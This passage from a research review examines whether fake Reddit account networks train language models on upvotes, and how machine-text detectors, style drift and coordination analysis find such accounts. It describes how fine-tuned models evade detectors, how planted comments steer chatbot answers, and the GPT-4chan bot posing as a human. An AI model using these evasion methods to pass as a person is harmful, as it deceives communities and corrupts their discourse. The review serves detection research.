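These comparisons did not account for a comment's topic or its author's popularity. Flagged comments were also longer, which may have helped in communities that like full answers. Seven of the favourable months came from r/teenagers, in a period that began in April 2022, so part of the apparent AI advantage may come from whatever the detector was flagging there before ChatGPT was released.

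Even so, the results fit the sceptics' argument that ordinary models already write acceptable comments. Most of the flagged text presumably came from off-the-shelf chatbots, and it usually scored about as well as long comments by people. A model trained on votes would have to score higher than that to justify the effort of training it.

### Why the counts miss well-adapted accounts

A detector mostly finds undisguised AI text. Suppose that each month people paste 1,000 chatbot comments into a subreddit, and a fake network posts another 100 in the community's own style. If the detector catches 40% of the pasted comments and 2% of the network's, it flags 402. If the network then grows tenfold, the total rises only to 420, which could easily look like ordinary variation. The study's length limit makes this worse, because it excludes the short jokes that do well in many subreddits.

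Text from a vote-trained model would not necessarily be hard to detect. Xu and Zubiaga found that training on human preferences can make text easier to detect. But we can't tell from a low count of flagged comments whether such a model is being used.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, examined whether AI-written posts were hiding a fall in human activity in advice subreddits such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport. They used average detector scores rather than labelling individual comments. They calculated how much the average in these communities changed between 2021–22 and 2024–25, then subtracted the change in hobby subreddits such as r/knitting. If a detector always overestimates the chance that certain writers used AI, this error cancels out as long as the mix of writers stays the same.

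The share of posts written by AI rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice subreddits than in the hobby ones. Comments showed no extra increase. With the more accurate of two detectors, the estimated difference for comments was slightly below zero, plus or minus a few points.

These figures measure the difference between two groups of subreddits, not the amount of AI text in either. If AI-written comments had risen by ten points in both groups, the difference would still have been zero. A network that spread its accounts across advice and hobby communities would therefore barely change the figures.

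Ibrahim and Zaki also had four language models write replies to real Reddit posts and tested how well detectors recognised them. The detector that La Cava and colleagues used gave a GPT-4o reply a more machine-like score than a human comment 79% of the time. For three newer models, the figure was between 55% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector probably did better in La Cava and colleagues' study, because some of the comments in this test were much shorter. Still, a flat or falling count after 2023 could mean that people had moved to models the detector couldn't recognise.

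### GPT-4chan and fox8

In 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an openly available language model on millions of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan notorious for hateful and extremist content. He called the result GPT-4chan and in June let it post on the board unsupervised, without telling users what it was. It copied the board's tone, and most of the people who argued with it didn't realise it was a program.

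GPT-4chan was trained to imitate 4chan posts, without any signal of approval. The site has no upvotes, so the model learned from popular and ignored posts alike. Most people there also post without an account, so the bot couldn't build a reputation. It could pass for a regular on a board where abuse and nonsense are normal, but that is little evidence of whether a similar model could earn a good reputation on r/askscience.

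Fox8 was a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found it because its operators carelessly let some accounts tweet ChatGPT's refusals, which often included the phrase "as an AI language model". They searched for the phrase and checked 100 of the accounts that had used it. Most seemed to belong to people talking about ChatGPT, but others were likely bots, and some of these linked to the same three websites. They then collected every account that linked to those sites.

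The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and many posted stolen selfies to look like real people. They had an average of 74 followers, about 14 of them from inside the network, so part of their apparent popularity came from one another. Any two of the accounts were also about 12 times as likely to have replied to each other as two accounts in a comparison group that had also tweeted the phrase.

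Text detectors could not reliably separate the fox8 accounts from human ones, but the pattern of links and replies revealed the network. Nothing suggests that its operators trained a model on likes or retweets. The case also shows that discovery can depend heavily on luck, because a search for refusals posted by accident finds only operators who don't read what their accounts post.

### Marketing accounts on Reddit

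Advertising is the clearest commercial use of fake approval on Reddit. 404 Media described a service in 2024 that used AI to mention customers' products in Reddit discussions. The service promised on its website that many of the comments "will get lots of upvotes". By the time of the report, Reddit had banned most of the accounts that the service's founder had shown as examples. The promise was a sales claim, and 404 Media found no sign that the service trained its model on upvotes.

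Some marketers plant comments on Reddit to reach people who never visit it. Chatbots and AI search tools draw many of their answers from the site, so a planted comment can later appear in a chatbot's advice. The moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because companies were planting them to influence these answers, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

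This means a fake account's comment on Reddit could influence the answer a chatbot gives to thousands of people, even if only thirty people read the comment itself. It doesn't have to persuade those thirty, as long as it stays up and looks credible enough for an AI tool to use. Upvotes may help with both, which gives marketers a reason to want them even if the voters never buy anything.

A developer's blog post, *Agentic Astroturfing Hits Reddit, UI Bakery Campaign Discovered*, describes accounts that collected karma before they began to advertise. The blogger looked at the month's top five posts that mentioned one software product. The accounts behind all five were mostly three to six months old and had earned 500 to 2,000 karma, usually with cat pictures or British memes, before they posted stories about the product solving a problem at work. Some of these stories did well, and the accounts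 had 2,000 to 4,000 karma by the time the blogger took screenshots.

This evidence is anecdotal. Nobody has established who ran the accounts, and the blogger does not accuse the software company. Some of the evidence that the posts share a template comes from ChatGPT, which the blogger asked to look for patterns. But if the blogger's report is accurate, it suggests a problem with the hypothesis about vote training, because an operator who needs karma only to look established can get it by posting pictures of cats and has little reason to train a language model.

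### Influence operations in the threat reports

OpenAI regularly reports on ChatGPT accounts that it has banned for misuse. Because the company can see what their operators asked for, it can match those requests to posts that later appeared online. It rates the reach of political influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, where 1 means the activity stays on one platform and doesn't spread.

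The cases below come from three 2026 OpenAI publications: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*.

| Operation and month of the report | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina, February | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers; typical posts got fewer than ten reactions, comments or shares | Low 4, because regional news sites ran some articles |
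| Pro-Russian commentary in Africa, February | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers; three others with almost none | Low 4, because news sites ran some articles |
| Posts for the Russian Rybar network, February | From 57 to more than 150,000 views for tweets written in one batch | High 3 |
| Chinese posts about US technology and tariffs, June | Little or no visible engagement on most posts | 1 |
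| Fake Russian research institute, August | Few views for typical posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most of its Telegram channels | Low 3 |

The Rybar tweets come close to a natural experiment. An operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and the least-viewed from one with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower count probably mattered more than AI authorship.

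Follower counts probably affect how many views a tweet gets, though six tweets can't prove it. They don't explain everything, since the most-viewed tweet had about one view for every four followers and the least-viewed had about one for every 15. Better wording and X's recommendation system might each account for some of that difference. Follower counts matter much less on Reddit.

The operations with the highest ratings reached people mainly through the press and didn't depend on winning votes from an online community. In October 2026 OpenAI reported on a Russian front organisation in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Much of what it published was the employees' own research, not AI text, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI rated this operation Category 5, the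 highest level it had yet disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). An Iranian operation got nearly 100 articles into real news outlets under the names of invented journalists, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026).

### Why the missing evidence is hard to interpret

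OpenAI can see how people use its own models, but not what operators do with open models that they download and train privately. It found signs of a large Chinese effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that ran on local computers. According to Schroeder and colleagues, small open models on ordinary hardware can already make it cheaper and faster to write short political posts in the voice of an invented person.

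Platforms can see the accounts but not how the model behind them was trained. Reddit could therefore remove a network trained on upvotes and record it as spam without learning about the training.

The lack of a known case is more reassuring if such a network would be likely to come to light. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that one exists. If investigators had an 80% chance of exposing both the network and its training, finding no such case should lower the estimate to about 8%. If they had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall to just 28%. The lower chance seems more realistic, because proof would probably require a leak, a confession or access to the operator's computers.

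The best evidence that fake account networks don't widely train language models on upvotes comes from their operators' own reports. Some operators used ChatGPT to polish these reports, which let OpenAI read about their methods. One Chinese team planned to keep testing topics, formats and audiences on Facebook, but OpenAI mentions no plan to train a model on the results. A team that had built such a model would have had good reason to mention it in a report meant to impress a manager or client. This evidence covers only a few operators, all of whom chose to use an American company's chatbot.

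## Detection from the writing: machine-text detectors and style drift

Anyone can read a suspected fake account's posts, and software can scan them in bulk. Possible signs of a fake account include comments that look machine-written, a sudden change in style, and a suspicious similarity to other accounts' writing. Honest people produce all of these signs too, and none of the published tests described below involved a model trained on a community's votes.

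### How a statistical detector works

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing one. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a detection paper, the most likely words after "President" were "Joe" at 37%, "Biden" at 24% and "Donald" at 11%. Chatbots favour words that a model rates as likely more consistently than people do.

A method called DetectGPT uses this difference by rewording a text slightly, many times over. If a machine wrote the original, the reworded versions usually have lower probabilities. If a person wrote it, they could be higher or lower. Producing and scoring all those versions takes a lot of computing, as *FIBER* (2026) explains. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) cut the cost about a hundredfold by comparing each word with the alternatives at that point in the text. This is the detector La Cava and colleagues used to count AI-written comments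 on Reddit. Its score is:

score = sum of (log p of the word used − expected log p) ÷ √(sum of the variances of log p)

Here log p is the logarithm of a word's probability, and the expected value and variance are taken over all the words that could have come next. Suppose the model always has three options, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A writer who used them in those proportions would score about 0, while one who always took the most likely word would score 1.5 after 5 words and 3.1 after 20, because the score grows with the square root of the length. Human text typically scores close to 0 and machine text about 3, according to the Fast-DetectGPT paper. Chatbots don't always take the most likely word, so their text has to be longer than 20 words to score this high.

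Many Reddit comments are too short for detectors to score reliably. Ibrahim and Zaki excluded anything under 200 characters for this reason, and in 2024–25 only 44% of comments in their advice subreddits and 27% in their hobby subreddits were long enough. Fast-DetectGPT gave machine-written posts a higher score than human ones 88% to 97% of the time, depending on which model wrote the posts. For comments, the range was only 55% to 79%. Binoculars, a detector that uses two language models, reached 94% on comments by GPT-4o but 70% on those by the newest model tested.

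### Trained classifiers and fine-tuned writers

A trained classifier learns from examples labelled as human-written or machine-written. It can use any regular difference between the two, such as how often emojis appear, so it does very well on text from the models it was trained on but may do badly on text from others.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested detectors on tweets about 11 controversial topics, with equal numbers of human and machine-written tweets. Some came from ordinary language models and others from models fine-tuned on real tweets. The results for GPT-4o were:

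| Who or what judged the tweets | Accuracy with ordinary GPT-4o | Accuracy with fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on output from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The 71.6% accuracy overstates what a platform could usually achieve, because it would rarely have labelled output from an operator's private model. A classifier trained on ordinary GPT-4o's tweets was right about the fine-tuned model's tweets only 50.5% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. Classifiers trained on output from other fine-tuned models reached 60% to 69%. Deliberately disguising machine-written text can lower accuracy further.

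The fine-tuned models learned from tweets regardless of likes, so they were trained to imitate a style, not to win approval. Dawkins and colleagues also expect detectors to do better on Reddit, where posts tend to be longer than tweets. Still, training a model to imitate high-scoring comments is similar, and these results suggest it would make single comments harder to detect.

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues had two language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. Existing detectors gave the imitation a more machine-like score than a real message 60% to 70% of the time. A classifier trained on such imitations did so 97% of the time, but the same two models had written the imitations it was trained and tested on. The figure fell to 71% on tweets from the fox8 network, which the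 classifier had not seen in training.

### Adding up an account's comments

Detectors do much better when they can average their scores over an account's posts. In Trokhymovych and colleagues' study, the classifier that was best at scoring whole accounts rated a tweet from the fox8 botnet as more likely to be machine-written than a human tweet 72% of the time. When it compared accounts using 20 tweets from each, the figure rose to about 97%, and with all the available tweets it reached 99%. Fox8 was easy to detect, since some of its accounts had revealed that they were bots and its text came from an early chatbot.

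Averaging removes random errors but not consistent ones. If the errors on each tweet were independent and the scores followed bell curves, 20 tweets would have raised 72% to about 99.5%. One likely reason for the shortfall is that some people's ordinary writing looks machine-like in every post, so analyzing more of their comments would increase a detector's confidence in the same mistake.

Someone who pastes in chatbot text for one comment in five may have an unremarkable average detector score but an unusually wide spread of scores. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) therefore also records the highest and lowest scores, the standard deviation and the share of scores above a cutoff. These figures could reveal that an account sometimes uses AI, though many honest accounts now do.

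### Measuring style drift

Style drift is a measurable change over time in the writing habits of one account. To measure it, a researcher can describe the account's early comments as a list of numbers, do the same for its late comments, and calculate the distance between the two lists. One common measure is cosine distance:

drift = 1 − (E · L) ÷ (|E| × |L|)

E and L are the early and late lists. E · L is the sum of each number in E times its match in L, and |E| is the square root of the sum of E's squared numbers. Suppose an account's early comments contain 6 commas, 1 exclamation mark and 2 uses of "lol" per hundred words, and its late comments contain 3, 4 and 0. Its drift is 1 − 22 ÷ (6.4 × 5), or about 0.31.

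Whether 0.31 is large depends on the features chosen and on how much people normally vary. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) measured normal variation among 2,144 Amazon reviewers, using a program trained on Reddit comments to turn each review into a list of numbers that captures its style. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, two by different people were 0.371 apart, and the best cutoff for separating the two groups was 0.265. A pair by different people was further apart than a pair by the same person 96% of the time. Each review was about 700 words long, so an investigator would have to combine many Reddit comments to get as much text.

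Authorship verification tests whether one person wrote two texts, and language models have mostly failed to evade it. Gupta and Ishihara asked six models to imitate 100 reviewers with especially consistent styles. Five of the models passed as the reviewer in no more than 2.5% of attempts. The sixth passed in 32.5%, largely by copying sentences from the reviewers' earlier work.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, had GPT-4o imitate particular people's emails, text messages and tweets. Six verification methods rejected most of the imitations, and rejected the tweets most firmly. One reason is that GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it was copying, who kept returning to favourite words and phrases.

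Both studies gave ordinary models instructions and examples, and neither tested a fine-tuned model. No authorship-verification study of accounts run by vote-trained models appears to have been published. The results are most relevant to bought or stolen accounts, where a model takes over from a person. An account that has used the same model since its first comment has no earlier human style to depart from, and its style could drift less than a real person's.

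### Why an account's style changes

The most suspicious cause of style drift is the sale of an account. In *Detecting Changed-Hands Online Review Accounts*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2021) wanted to find accounts that spammers had bought for their good reputations. They mention Reddit users who collect karma to sell their accounts. They had no confirmed examples, so they made artificial ones by joining one reviewer's history to another's. Their program compared groups of five reviews on features such as sentence length, punctuation and common words, then looked for a point where the similarity dropped.

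It classified 76% of Amazon accounts and 82% of Yelp accounts correctly in tests where half the accounts were joined. Real buyers may be easier to catch because they start promoting products, or harder because they may try to write like the previous owner. *Compromised account detection using authorship verification* (2022) applied a similar idea to hijacked Twitter accounts.

When an account's owner writes about a new topic, the change in style can look like a change of owner. Fei and colleagues think the Amazon accounts were harder to classify than the Yelp accounts because their owners reviewed many kinds of product, while the Yelp reviews were all of hotels. For some of their methods, Zeng and Nini reduced the influence of topic by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with grammatical labels. This left punctuation and words such as "of" and "but", which depend less on the subject.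 The replacement can't remove a change of tone, and someone who usually jokes about football may write long, careful sentences in a bereavement subreddit.

If an operator switches to another language model, the style of every account in the network may shift at once. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to decide whether a review came from a person or from one of their six models, and it was right 87% of the time. It often confused GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.2 Pro, so an upgrade to another model from the same company might be harder to detect. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also describes tendencies that most models share despite their different styles. A model that kept training on new votes could drift more gradually toward the writing the community prefers.

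People's writing also changes for ordinary reasons, such as growing up or starting to dictate comments on a phone. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes software that looks for sudden changes in predictability and sentence structure as signs that an account has a new owner or has become automated. But a real user who starts asking a chatbot to correct their grammar could cause the same changes. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (2020) combined changes in style with other evidence, including profile changes and the time between them, to find repurposed Twitter accounts.

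Style drift is least useful for accounts with little history, and many of the accounts a Reddit moderator most wants to check are only weeks old. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026), which studied changes to computer code, found that accounts without a stable style got weaker protection. It did not test gradual changes in style.

### Accounts that write too much alike

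The distance used to compare one account's early and late comments can also be used to compare two accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used a similar measure on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where four accounts had posted 32% of the comments in the study's first period. The study measured how similar the comments were within each account and between the four, with 200 other accounts as a baseline. On Reddit, the baseline should come from the same subreddit as the accounts being compared, because regulars share topics, slang and jokes.

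Comparing accounts can reveal coordination that a detector would miss by judging each message separately, a limitation that *TeleTwin* (2026) points out in its study of Telegram. But comparing every pair of accounts can also produce many false matches. A subreddit with 10,000 active accounts has about 50 million pairs. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 looked suspiciously alike, there would be about 5,000 false matches, compared with 1,225 real ones in a network of fifty accounts. Investigators can narrow the search by looking for groups in which nearly every account resembles the others, since chance matches are less likely to form such a group.

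The similarity of the accounts' writing also depends on the model. In Gupta and Ishihara's experiment, two of the six models produced tightly clustered text even though they were imitating 100 different people. The other four models' text varied about as much as the human reviewers' did.

A real match in writing style may only mean that two strangers asked the same chatbot to polish their comments. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that the complexity of creative writing, news articles and academic preprints varied less after ChatGPT's release.

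### How many flags would be right

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when fake accounts are rare. Suppose 1% of a site's million accounts are fake, and a test catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of the real accounts. It would flag 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 real ones.

| | Fake accounts | Real accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,000 | 9,900 |

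Only 9,000 of the 18,900 flags, or 48%, are right. If half the accounts were fake, as in many research tests, 99% of the same detector's flags would be right. Accuracy figures in papers can therefore make a detector look far more useful than it would be on a real site.

Fei and colleagues' results for Amazon imply that their program wrongly flagged about 21% of the accounts that had not changed hands. If 1% of a site's accounts had been sold, only about 3% of the program's flags would be correct. The program could still help a site choose accounts to inspect more closely, but banning every flagged account would mostly remove honest users.

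A second test can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the site in the example ran another test with the same error rates on the 18,900 flagged accounts. It would flag 8,100 of the fakes and only 99 real accounts, so nearly 99% of the remaining flags would be right. But two tests based on writing often make the same mistakes. Someone who starts using a chatbot to translate their comments may write machine-like text, show sudden style drift and resemble other users of that chatbot. Evidence from outside the text, such as timing or links between accounts, is more likely to be independent.

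### Honest people whose writing gets flagged

Detectors may wrongly flag some groups' writing more often than others'. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran nearly 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from subreddits for autistic people and 1.5% from general subreddits. Posts from the autism subreddits were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often. When Chambers and Kelley used only the first 300 words of longer posts, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

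OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognise text by GPT-2, so these figures can't show how current detectors treat autistic writers. Chambers and Kelley also had to infer who was autistic from where people posted. The two groups may have written about different things, and some of the newer posts may really have been AI-written. Posts from the autism subreddits were about as predictable as the others, or slightly less so, which doesn't fit the usual explanation that such errors happen because the writing is more predictable.

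Small error rates add up for people who post often. If each post had an independent 1.9% chance of being wrongly flagged, someone with 100 posts would have an 85% chance of at least one flag. At 1.5%, the chance would be 78%. A moderator who treated a single flagged post as proof would eventually accuse most regular users.

There is more evidence of bias against people writing in a second language. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which found that several detectors were more likely to flag non-native English writers. The detection company Turnitin replied that its tool showed a significant difference only for texts under 300 words. Most Reddit comments are much shorter than that, so this would not help many people there.

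A detector may also correctly flag AI-written text from an honest account, because some people use AI to translate or edit. Dawkins and colleagues point out that AI can help people write clearly in a language they don't know well, and they recommend treating detection as only one piece of evidence. Trokhymovych and colleagues say their detector should not ban accounts automatically. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also warn in their research review, *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, that false positives erode users' trust.

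### Does training for approval hide the marks?

Training on a community's comments probably removes some signs of machine writing. In Dawkins and colleagues' study, ordinary GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people did and used far more emojis. Fine-tuning on human tweets made both differences negligible but introduced a new one, as the fine-tuned model used fewer hashtags than people did.

Rewarding a model for approval may leave other signs in its writing. Xu and Zubiaga found that their preference-trained models wrote answers that were longer, easier to detect, and less varied in grammar and meaning. They suggest that machine-written training data contributed to the extra length. A model trained on old Reddit comments would mostly avoid machine-written data, but it could still learn to overuse whatever wins votes.

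Real people have favourite phrases, so some repetition can make one account look human, but the same phrases across fifty accounts would connect them. Vote training could therefore make the whole network easier to find, even while making each comment harder to identify. Testing this would require training two models on the same subreddit, one with votes and one without, and comparing how easily detectors found their comments, accounts and networks.

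## Detection from accounts and behaviour: age, reply patterns and coordination

Training a model on votes changes what an account writes, but not when the account was created, how many other accounts the same person runs or which computer that person logs in from. Detectors that use these signals should therefore be harder to fool with good writing than detectors that analyse the comments, as Meta also argues. But most of the published tests used Twitter accounts, many of them from before chatbots existed, and plenty of honest people behave in ways that look suspicious.

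### Account age and history

Fake accounts tend to be young because platforms remove them and their operators have to create new ones. Young accounts have had little time to collect followers or karma, and an operator can't change the creation date the platform recorded.

*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) tested how well details about an account identify bots. It used 2,432 Twitter accounts labelled by human reviewers, 43% of them as bots. Katyal's program used 24 features, including the account's age, its posts and new followers per day, the ratio of accounts it followed to its own followers, and whether it had a profile picture. The program gave a random bot a higher score than a random human 97.7% of the time. A program that used only simple counts from the profile text and one tweet, such as the number of links and hashtags, did so 83.0% of the time. Combining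 the two raised the figure only to 98.1%.

Many of the human accounts apparently belonged to celebrities or organisations. About 46% of the human accounts had Twitter's verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, and the human accounts had gained an average of 741 followers a day. Telling a celebrity from a spam bot is easier than telling a fake hobbyist from a real one. The accounts also date from 2017 and 2018, before language models could run a convincing account and before Twitter began selling badges. Follower counts helped the program a good deal, but they matter much less on Reddit.

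In a final test, the program wrongly flagged 14 of 416 real accounts and missed 37 of 314 bots. At those error rates, if 1% of a site's accounts were bots, only about 21% of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

Katyal also edited the bots' tweets to make them look more human and found that the account-history program was as accurate as before. This result was guaranteed, because none of the program's features depend on what the tweets say. However, an operator careful enough to improve the writing may also run accounts with more convincing histories, which could fool the program.

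On Reddit, a rule based on account age catches newcomers and people who open a second account to ask about a divorce or an embarrassing illness. Age may be more useful for judging groups of accounts. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxic behaviour in fan communities for romance games, suggests tracking the share of posts from accounts less than 30 days old. Ordinary turnover would be unlikely to explain a jump from 5% to 40% in one evening, though the release of a popular game might cause one. The paper recommends this measure as one of five signals for deciding what human moderators should review first, not as proof.

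### Old accounts that suddenly change

An old account is only weak evidence of an honest user, because spammers buy accounts and other operators prepare their own long in advance. Katyal acknowledges that features based on age fail in both cases.

Investigators can learn more from a long silence followed by new behaviour. Someone who acquires an account gets its creation date and old posts but usually wants to use it for something else. Katyal gives the example of an account with six years of quiet posts about a hobby, then six weeks of coordinated political messages. Only the change would look odd, because the account's age and profile would be normal.

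Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, measured how the behaviour of Twitter accounts changed over time. They turned each account's history into a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a retweet, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. They cut the string into segments and calculated how much each one differed from what came before, on a scale from 0 to 1. For real accounts, most differences were between 0.1 and 0.3. Bots tended to change either very little or a great deal.

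The researchers tested a program that used only these differences on about 75,000 labelled accounts. It scored 0.86 on F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of fakes caught, where 1 is perfect. Botometer-v4, a well-known detector with more than 1,000 features, scored 0.92. A score of 0.86 is good for such a simple program, which works without assessing how human the writing sounds.

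Real people also abandon accounts and come back to them. Someone who joined Reddit to discuss a video game may return five years later with questions about a new baby. Others hardly change, such as a user who posts only a daily crossword time. This signal, like style drift, also misses accounts that software has run from the start.

### How an account replies

Reply speed can reveal automation. The Zurich team's comments had a median length of 226 words, which would take someone typing 40 words a minute nearly six minutes to write. A reply of that length one minute after a post appears suggests that the writer used a chatbot or pasted in prepared text. However, a person who answers the same technical question every week may also reply that quickly by pasting in a standard answer.

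Posting at every hour of the day suggests software or a shared account, because people sleep. If one person approves the comments of fifty accounts, all fifty may go silent when that person sleeps. Neither pattern is proof, because new parents and night-shift workers post at unusual hours, and most people in one country sleep at about the same time.

*TRACE-Bot* measures how regular the order of an account's actions is. It writes O for each original tweet, R for each retweet and P for each reply, then compresses the string much as a zip program would. A repetitive string such as ORPORPORPORP compresses to a smaller size than an irregular one of the same length, because the computer can store the pattern once and repeat it. A small compressed size therefore suggests a routine, which is more typical of software than of people.

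The full detector also uses profile data and the text-detector scores described earlier. Its developers tested different parts of it on the fox8 botnet and on BotSim-24, a simulated botnet run by language models:

| Data the detector used | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile data only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Action sequences only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
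| Text-detector scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Action sequences helped on fox8 but did little better than guessing on the simulated botnet. Profile data alone matched or beat the full detector, perhaps partly because of how researchers assembled the data. The real accounts in the fox8 test came from collections dated 2017 to 2019, while Yang and Menczer reported the fox8 botnet in 2023. The profile data included each account's creation date, so the detector may have learned to tell the collections apart rather than to recognise bots.

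Reply patterns can also link accounts. Glenski and Weninger found that nearly all Reddit comments reply to strangers, so two accounts that often answer each other stand out. In *TROLLMAGNIFIER* (2022), Saeed, Ali and colleagues studied 335 accounts that Reddit had linked to a Russian influence campaign between 2015 and 2018. These accounts replied to one another's comments 49 times, whereas 1,000 random users of the same subreddits never did. But those replies made up less than 1% of the Russian accounts' comments, so an investigator could read many comments without finding one. The signal is even weaker in a small subreddit, where the regulars know each other and talk every day.

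Collecting votes with one polished comment and never answering a follow-up question is weak evidence that an account is fake, because many people comment once and leave, and software can continue a conversation. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* that most busy threads on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, contained replies to replies. The conversations were shallow, though. In threads with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically three comments, and it was hardly longer in the biggest threads.

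### How AI agents vote

The Moltbook study is one of the few sources of data on how AI agents vote. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia first posted it in February 2026, and the October version covers eight months, more than 4 million posts and about 185,000 active agents. They found that a post's upvotes grew more slowly than its comments:

average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)^0.79

A post with ten times as many comments as another therefore had only about six times as many upvotes. An earlier study of Reddit put the exponent at about 1, so ten times the comments went with about ten times the upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues checked whether downvotes, author popularity or post age could explain the difference, but none did, and the cause is still unknown.

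If AI agents on Reddit also commented more readily than they voted, threads full of them might have unusually few upvotes for their number of comments. But the finding describes averages over millions of posts, so it would be a poor test of a single thread. A Reddit post with 200 comments and 15 upvotes is usually an argument between people. A network of fake accounts might also upvote its own posts, which would produce the opposite pattern.

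Other behaviour on Moltbook looked much more human. As a post aged, new comments tailed off at nearly the same rate as researchers had found on Twitter, and a few posts attracted most of the discussion. Patterns like these are weak evidence of whether the participants are people.

### Linking accounts through shared actions

Accounts run by one operator tend to share targets, so they post the same links, enter the same threads or boost the same people. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), methods for detecting such accounts assume that honest users normally behave somewhat differently from one another.

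Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, describe a recent version of the approach:

1. List what each account acted on. They used retweeted posts, hashtags and web links. On Reddit, an investigator could use the threads in which an account commented.
2. Give rare items more weight, using the formula weight = ln(1 + N ÷ n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a thread that 5,000 of them joined has a weight of 1.1, and one that only ten joined has a weight of 6.9.
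3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, with the cosine measure used earlier for writing style.
4. Shuffle the items among the accounts many times, keeping each account as active and each item about as popular as before, and count how often chance alone produces a similarity at least as high.
5. Link the pairs whose similarity would be surprising by chance, then look for accounts with many such links or for tightly connected groups.

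Step 4 matters because very active accounts overlap by chance. In data on a Cuban operation, two accounts with ten hashtag uses each typically had a chance similarity of about 0.2, compared with more than 0.9 for two accounts with 500 uses each. Silva and colleagues describe two pairs of accounts that both had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce that much similarity less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active one.

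Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine government-linked operations that Twitter had identified, comparing their accounts with others that discussed similar topics at the same time. On average, their best version ranked a random operation account above a random comparison account 75% of the time. The figure was nearly 100% for one Venezuelan operation but only 34% for an Iranian one, whose accounts tended to look less coordinated than the comparison accounts. The test left out about half of the operation accounts because they had shared too few items to compare.

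People with a common interest can look coordinated too. Two regulars in a subreddit about sourdough may have joined hundreds of the same threads, which few other Reddit users have seen. If the baseline came from shuffling threads across the whole site, this overlap would look very unlikely to be chance. Silva and colleagues' method doesn't adjust for topics or communities, so on Reddit it would need a baseline from the same subreddit, as comparisons of writing style do.

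Some researchers combine several kinds of similarity between accounts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) built separate networks from shared retweets, hashtags, web links, images and wording, kept only the most similar pairs of accounts in each, and merged the results. In one collection of posts, only shared retweets and wording still connected any accounts after this step, so a search using only web links or hashtags would have found nothing.

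### Dense groups among independent users

Finding a tightly connected group of accounts does not prove that anyone organised it. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) covers 26 known operations and seven kinds of shared action. For almost every kind of action, a search could find a group of accounts that acted together far more than chance would predict, even when the group did not match the operation. Search programs always return the densest group they can find, whether or not a coordinated network exists.

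Whether accounts look coordinated also depends on what counts as chance. Iannucci and colleagues compared accounts' timing with several models of independent behaviour. One kept each person's usual hours, so two people who both post late at night would not look coordinated for that reason alone. Another kept the times at which everyone had reacted to an item, so people would not look coordinated just because they joined a rush of comments after breaking news. For most kinds of action, the choice of model affected how detectable the operation appeared.

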